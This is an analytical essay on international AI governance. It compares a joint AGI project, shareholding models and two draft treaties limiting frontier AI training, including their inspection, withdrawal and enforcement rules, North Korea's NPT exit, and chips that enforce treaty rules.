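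**Secrets are harder to protect** when more countries are involved, as Forethought acknowledges. Its proposal would limit the risk by choosing founders that mostly trust one another and giving later members less access. Intelsat gave all its members free access to its inventions and technical data, which an AGI project could hardly do. But several private companies guarding similar models might be easier to steal from than one project under military-grade security, so a joint project is not necessarily worse than the present situation.

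**Excluding China** could start the race the project is supposed to prevent. Forethought would invite China to join later and assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. But the terms are poor for a country with advanced AI of its own. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would receive a little under 1% of the equity from the share for countries in good standing. If it also bought the entire 23% open to later members, it would have about 24%, still too little to block a major decision alone. In return, China would have to give up independent frontier training.

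The rival to Intelsat that the Soviet Union launched in 1971 stayed small. But the Soviet Union was far behind in communications satellites and had little need for international telephone links, whereas China is close behind the United States in AI. China would probably continue its own programme, and the joint project might then have to hurry after all. Better terms for China might help, such as a promise that no majority could use the system against it, with inspectors to check this. The United States would have to give up some control to make the promise believable.

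### Selling shares instead of sharing control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a less ambitious arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He suggests leaving development to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments around the world to buy their shares. A government would set safety rules, the companies would improve their own governance, and investors would get stronger protection against expropriation. States could add international agreements where useful. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* reports Bostrom's argument that the model would be robust because it relies on familiar property rights.

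Bostrom considers his model very imperfect and says he does not have a very high level of conviction in it, but he thinks it is more inclusive and practical than a copy of Intelsat, especially if AGI is near. Foreign investors could start buying shares long before governments finished negotiating a treaty. Investors who earned money from a company's success would also have less reason to sabotage it.

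But dividends would not compensate a country for blackouts or a military threat, and its shares would not give it a kill switch. The government of the company's home country could still take control of the AI, and foreign shareholders might only be able to sue in that country's courts. Shareholding therefore protects outsiders' income better than their security. The allies could buy shares now while they negotiate over the model weights and data centres, where they need more than a financial stake.

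## Draft treaties to limit frontier AI: what happens to a state that defects

Members of a joint AI project can hope for profits and access to the system, but a treaty that limits AI offers its members mainly the assurance that the others are holding back too. A single state that secretly breaks the limits can therefore make the treaty worthless. Two recent proposals would treat such a state very differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty under which no country could leave and keep its AI chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concentrates on how such a treaty should end, and would let a member leave on four months' notice.

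### A council of two

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress towards *artificial superintelligence*, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The treaty would mainly limit the number of computing operations used to train a model. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval in advance. Owners would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. A hidden cluster of 16 chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would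 also restrict research into more efficient training, because otherwise the same number of operations would produce more capable models every year.

Two bodies would run the scheme. The Executive Council would start with the United States and China as its only members, and both would have to agree to any new decision. The Coalition Technical Body would track chips from the factory to the data centre, check how they are used and monitor the medium-sized training runs. Either Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each medium-sized run in writing at the site, so either country could stop a run in the other.

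A deadlock prevents new training runs from starting, but it also prevents the two powers from tightening the rules. Scher and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless both powers approve it.

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether a great power should have a veto of this kind. The 2025 draft gives one to both the United States and China. Neither has to fear that a hostile majority will outvote it, but each can use its veto to protect itself or a friendly state.

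### From a suspicion to an attack

Under the 2025 draft, a member that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The accuser can then ask the Council to settle the matter, or request a *challenge inspection*, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. If the Council approves the inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member may search anyone who leaves. The accuser and the accused must both accept the inspectors, and no country has to allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

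Scher and colleagues borrowed challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the default. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under the draft AI treaty, it goes ahead only if the United States and China both agree, and neither has to abstain in its own case. China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or in a friendly country.

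The draft partly makes up for this by giving the two powers other sources of information. Each would run its own verification programme, using satellites and other intelligence, and would receive everything the technical body learns. Members would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Even if a veto kept inspectors out of a building, a rival could still monitor the building's power consumption or talk to its engineers.

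Under the draft, everyone must presume that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the Council would not have to prove what the accused government intended. This is sensible, because a government acting in bad faith can always claim that a banned training run was for medical research. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the offender give up AI hardware.

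Any member could also take *protective actions*, which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. It would need "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to, but not the Council's approval. The target could be a member, a former member or a country that never joined. The attacker should first try sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. It would have to act proportionately, publish its reasons, and stop once the danger has passed. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

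The voting rules are therefore strictest for the mildest measures, since an inspection needs the consent of both powers and an air strike needs no consent at all. A government that can't get an inspection approved will be tempted to turn to sabotage, so the draft should make inspections much easier to start than attacks.

### A limit that expires

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed on a similar limit on computing power, though he gives no figure. He also assumes that they comply mainly to protect their reputations and that they cannot switch off one another's chips. He then asks what should have to happen before they raise the limit, and calls this a *relaxation condition*.

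A good condition for raising the limit would track the real danger, be easy to verify, leave governments some freedom and, ideally, have worked in an earlier treaty. No candidate does well on all four tests, and a hostile member could exploit several of them. If members agreed to raise the limit after a period without AI accidents, anyone who wanted to keep it could cause an accident. If they agreed to wait for a global AI project that had to include a certain country, that country could keep the limit in force by refusing to join. A council of experts would be harder to manipulate, but governments might disagree with it about how much risk to accept.

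Finke recommends postponing the choice. The limit would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes human control. If the members could not then agree to accept the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Finke borrowed this approach from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, but that convention committed countries to research before they agreed on any limits, whereas his treaty would impose limits from the first day.

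This default helps a member that wants the treaty to fail. If an extension needs everyone's consent, one government can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the limit to expire. Finke suggests that a designated group of members could approve the conditions if unanimity seems unattainable. The founders should give the same group the power to extend the treaty, or the government that wants it to fail will block the extension instead.

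### Twelve months' notice or four

Both proposals would let a country withdraw because of "extraordinary events", a standard phrase in arms control treaties. The proposals differ in how long the country must wait before leaving and what it can take with it.

| | 2025 draft | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China, then as many others as possible | NATO countries and China |
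| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Who can change the limit | The United States and China together | The members, once they agree on conditions |
| Response to a breach | Inspections, penalties and protective actions | Mainly damage to reputation, and possibly sanctions |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 4 months |
| Chips of a departing state | It must hand them over or disable them | It keeps them |

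Scher and colleagues worry most about the departing state. They believe a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so they use the 12 months to remove that state's means of building one. It would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under supervision. Afterwards it would still be subject to protective actions, like any other state outside the treaty.

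Finke worries more about a country that never joined. Such a country could obtain enough chips for a training run at the limit and start to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that had to wait a year to withdraw could fall behind. Four months is a fairly short notice period, since about 72% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites have longer ones. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

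The two proposals differ mainly on whether members can stop an outsider. Scher and colleagues rely on export controls and, if necessary, force. Finke assumes that members may not be able to prevent or predict the outsider's progress, though he accepts that good chip monitoring would change this.

Even on his assumptions, a short notice period is a poor answer to the threat. Once one member leaves, the others have to consider leaving too, and if they do, they lose their limits on one another as well as on the outsider. A safer treaty would let a supermajority raise the limit for everybody in an emergency and require longer notice from a country that wants to leave alone.

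### North Korea's exit

North Korea is the only country to have used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision. (Finke gives the notice period as six months.)

In early 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection after finding signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June, after talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The next year, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors.

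The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, claiming it had already served the rest of its notice period in 1993. It blamed American hostility and a resolution by the Agency. Many governments, including that of the United States, still do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council responded with sanctions, but these have not made it disarm.

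In 1993 the notice period gave the United States time to negotiate a freeze that lasted about eight years. It was useless in 2003, because North Korea counted the time that had already passed under its 1993 notice. An AI treaty should state explicitly that the notice period starts again whenever a state suspends its withdrawal and later renews it, but neither proposal includes such a rule.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's requirement that a withdrawing state give reasons achieved little. A state that wants to leave can always cite an extraordinary event, and the dispute over whether North Korea's reasons were valid did not bring the inspectors back.

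North Korea also kept the reactor and spent fuel it had as a member when it left. The 2025 draft addresses this by requiring a departing state to give up its chips. A determined government would probably refuse, as North Korea would have refused to hand over its plutonium. But refusing would clearly violate the treaty while that government was still bound by it, so the other members would not have to spend the year arguing about whether the withdrawal was legal. Under Finke's clause, a departing state could keep its chips and start training on them after four months.

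North Korea carried out its first nuclear test almost four years after it withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that already has a large data centre might need only a few months to train a dangerous model, so the other members of an AI treaty would have to agree on their response in advance.

### One defector under both treaties

A member that secretly trains a model above the limit might respond to the others' suspicions by delaying their inspectors, disputing the findings, voting against any penalty and finally giving notice of withdrawal. Under the 2025 draft, the result depends on whether that member sits on the Council.

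| The defector's move | 2025 draft, ordinary member | 2025 draft, United States or China | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays inspections | The two powers can order an inspection together, and either can block it. The defector can also reject inspectors. | The defector vetoes the inspection. Its rival can still gather intelligence. | Members would have to agree on an inspection procedure separately. |
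| Disputes the findings | The two powers decide together. The defector has no vote. | The defector blocks any official finding. | No body rules on breaches, so each government judges for itself. |
| Votes against action | Either power can block penalties by the Council, but any member can take protective action. | The defector blocks penalties by the Council. Others can act alone. | Others can impose their own sanctions. Any permanent member can block action by the UN Security Council. |
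| Gives notice | It stays bound for 12 months and must surrender its chips. | It has the same duties, but enforcing them could mean war. | It is free after four months. The others can give notice too. |

The 2025 draft works best against an ordinary member without powerful allies. The defector has no vote to misuse, and it can't stall for long because it must answer within five days and open its site within 24 hours of the Council's order. Its best remaining tactic is to reject one inspector after another. The technical body is supposed to prepare lists of acceptable inspectors in advance, which would help if the treaty also set a deadline for choosing from them.

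If China or the United States protects the defector, the procedure stops at the first step. Russia shielded Syria in the Security Council in the same way, and other governments responded by moving the investigation to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where no state had a veto. The draft AI treaty has no second body that governments could use instead.

If one of the two powers defects, the other can only tolerate the violation, leave the treaty or attack. Taking away the defector's vote would let the accuser decide alone, because the council has only two members. It would be better to restore the default from the Chemical Weapons Convention, so that an inspection goes ahead unless both powers object. Neither power could then block an inspection of its own sites, and the limit of 20 inspections a year would keep either from using them to harass the other. Penalties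 could still require both votes.

Under Finke's proposal, a defector gains little by giving notice openly, because rivals that give their own notice a week later are free to train only a week after it is. The head start comes from training secretly before giving notice, and Finke leaves the question of how to detect this to other work. He also does not say how the other states should respond to a withdrawal they consider illegitimate.

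### Chips that enforce the rules

Both treaties depend on governments to obey rules they may come to dislike. With *hardware-enabled guarantees*, AI chips would enforce some of those rules themselves. In *Part III*, the last of three reports on the idea for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips in tamper-resistant casings. Each chip would have a second processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has done and restrict what it does next.

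Governments could use such chips in two kinds of agreement. In a verification agreement, the chips only provide proof, and the members decide how to respond to a violation. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as a training run above the limit. A government that lost a vote or left the treaty could not escape the rules on its existing chips, which would still enforce them. It would have to make or buy unrestricted chips, which would take time and might alert the others.

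Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when an agreement is stable. Two powers each get a value of 1 from cooperating. If one cheats, they race. The winner gets *W*, and the loser gets nothing. There is also a chance *c* that the race ends in a catastrophe, which leaves both with nothing. If the first to cheat wins a race that avoids catastrophe with probability *p*, honesty is the better choice when:

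*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the treaty and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a power should cheat only if it expects to win more than 74% of the time. Quick detection keeps its chance of winning close to 50%, because the other side can start racing almost immediately. But if winning is worth twice as much as keeping the treaty, the threshold falls to 56%, and even a small head start may be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

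The model probably makes agreements look more stable than they are, because it treats losing the race as being as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this problem. If the loser kept half the value of cooperation, the threshold in the first example would fall from 74% to 61%. Aarne and Petrie also wrongly claim that cheating is never worthwhile once *c*, the chance of catastrophe, exceeds 1/*W*. Their own formula gives a limit of 1 − 1/*W*. If winning is worth 5, *c* would have to exceed 80%, not 20%.

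Aarne and Petrie think that a verification agreement would probably be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules. If a power cheats under a verification agreement, its rival can drop its own limits at once. But if a power disables the rules in its own chips, its rival's chips remain restricted, which gives the cheater a longer lead. Enforcement by chips is better if even a brief violation could be decisive, since verification only detects a violation after it has begun.

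### Who writes the rules for the chips

Even when chips enforce the rules, somebody still has to vote on what the rules are. In the basic design by Aarne and Petrie, a small group of major powers must all cryptographically sign each update. Every update expires after a fixed period, perhaps three months, and chips without a valid update shut down. This forces everyone to install new rules, but it also lets one power threaten to shut down the world's AI chips by withholding its signature. The threat would be especially dangerous from a power that had already found a way around the controls on its own chips.

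Aarne and Petrie propose that when the powers can't agree on new rules, a majority of them could extend the existing ones. This would not work for the United States and China alone, because a majority of two requires both. If one signature were enough, a power could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest building the signing devices so that they can't approve two conflicting versions, but leave the details to future research.

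The powers could instead decide on updates by a supermajority of many countries. No single government could then block an update, but the others could adopt a rule that slows one country's chips. The major powers would therefore probably insist on vetoes. A partial safeguard is to guarantee every chip owner some basic uses, such as running approved models, that no later update can remove.

Each power would also worry about hidden flaws in chips that its rival designed. The two sides could each supply a security processor and let the chip work only when both processors give the same result. Inspectors could also take random chips apart. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. A government could still claim that some chips had disappeared in transit and use them in secret, so chips might also need licences that have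 to be renewed regularly, and members could refuse to renew them for missing chips.

Chips that could withstand a hostile government are not ready yet, and Scher and colleagues consider two to five years a realistic estimate for developing them. Until then, they would rely on inspectors in the data centres and switch off chips that nobody can monitor properly.

### Nuclear powers, false alarms and the strongest members

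Threats of protective action are hard to believe when the target has nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but none of these targets had nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's main reactor site, but the plan risked a war in which North Korea could have shelled Seoul. An attack on Chinese or American data centres would be far more dangerous.

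Scher and colleagues argue that leaders who understood the danger of superintelligence would be willing to use limited force. But a government that shared this view would have little reason to build superintelligence, while one that did not would probably see an attack as an attempt to keep it weak, and a promise not to retaliate would hardly restrain it. Cyber sabotage is a more believable threat because it kills fewer people and the attacker can deny it. But against a nuclear power, the treaty would have to rely mostly on early detection and on the prospect that the other side will resume its own programme.

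False accusations are also a serious risk, since each member decides for itself whether its evidence is credible. In 2003 the United States and the United Kingdom invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. A data centre training a banned model may look the same from outside as one running permitted software. The legal basis for an attack is also weak. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers doubt that this covers a training run. A country that never joined the treaty has not consented to being attacked under it.

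The draft requires the Council to review each attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Requiring the technical body to confirm the facts before any use of force would reduce the risk of a mistake. This would take little time if inspectors already had access to the site. If the accused state had refused them access, they could report the refusal instead.

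The rules also give the two strongest members, the United States and China, power over the rest. They could amend the treaty for everyone without a vote by any other country. They would see everything the technical body learned about other countries' AI, decide who could buy chip-making equipment, and be able to cap the world's production of AI chips. They could use these powers to protect their own companies, and no other member could stop them. This would be capture as these cases define it, and it would be legal under the founding treaty.

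Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because it can act quickly and reflects who leads in AI. They would also let it admit other powerful countries. Speed is a good reason to let two governments handle emergencies, but it doesn't justify giving them sole control over amendments, which are rarely urgent. Amendments could require the consent of both governments and a two-thirds vote of the other members. The other members could also review protective actions by the same majority, with the attacker and the target excluded from the vote.
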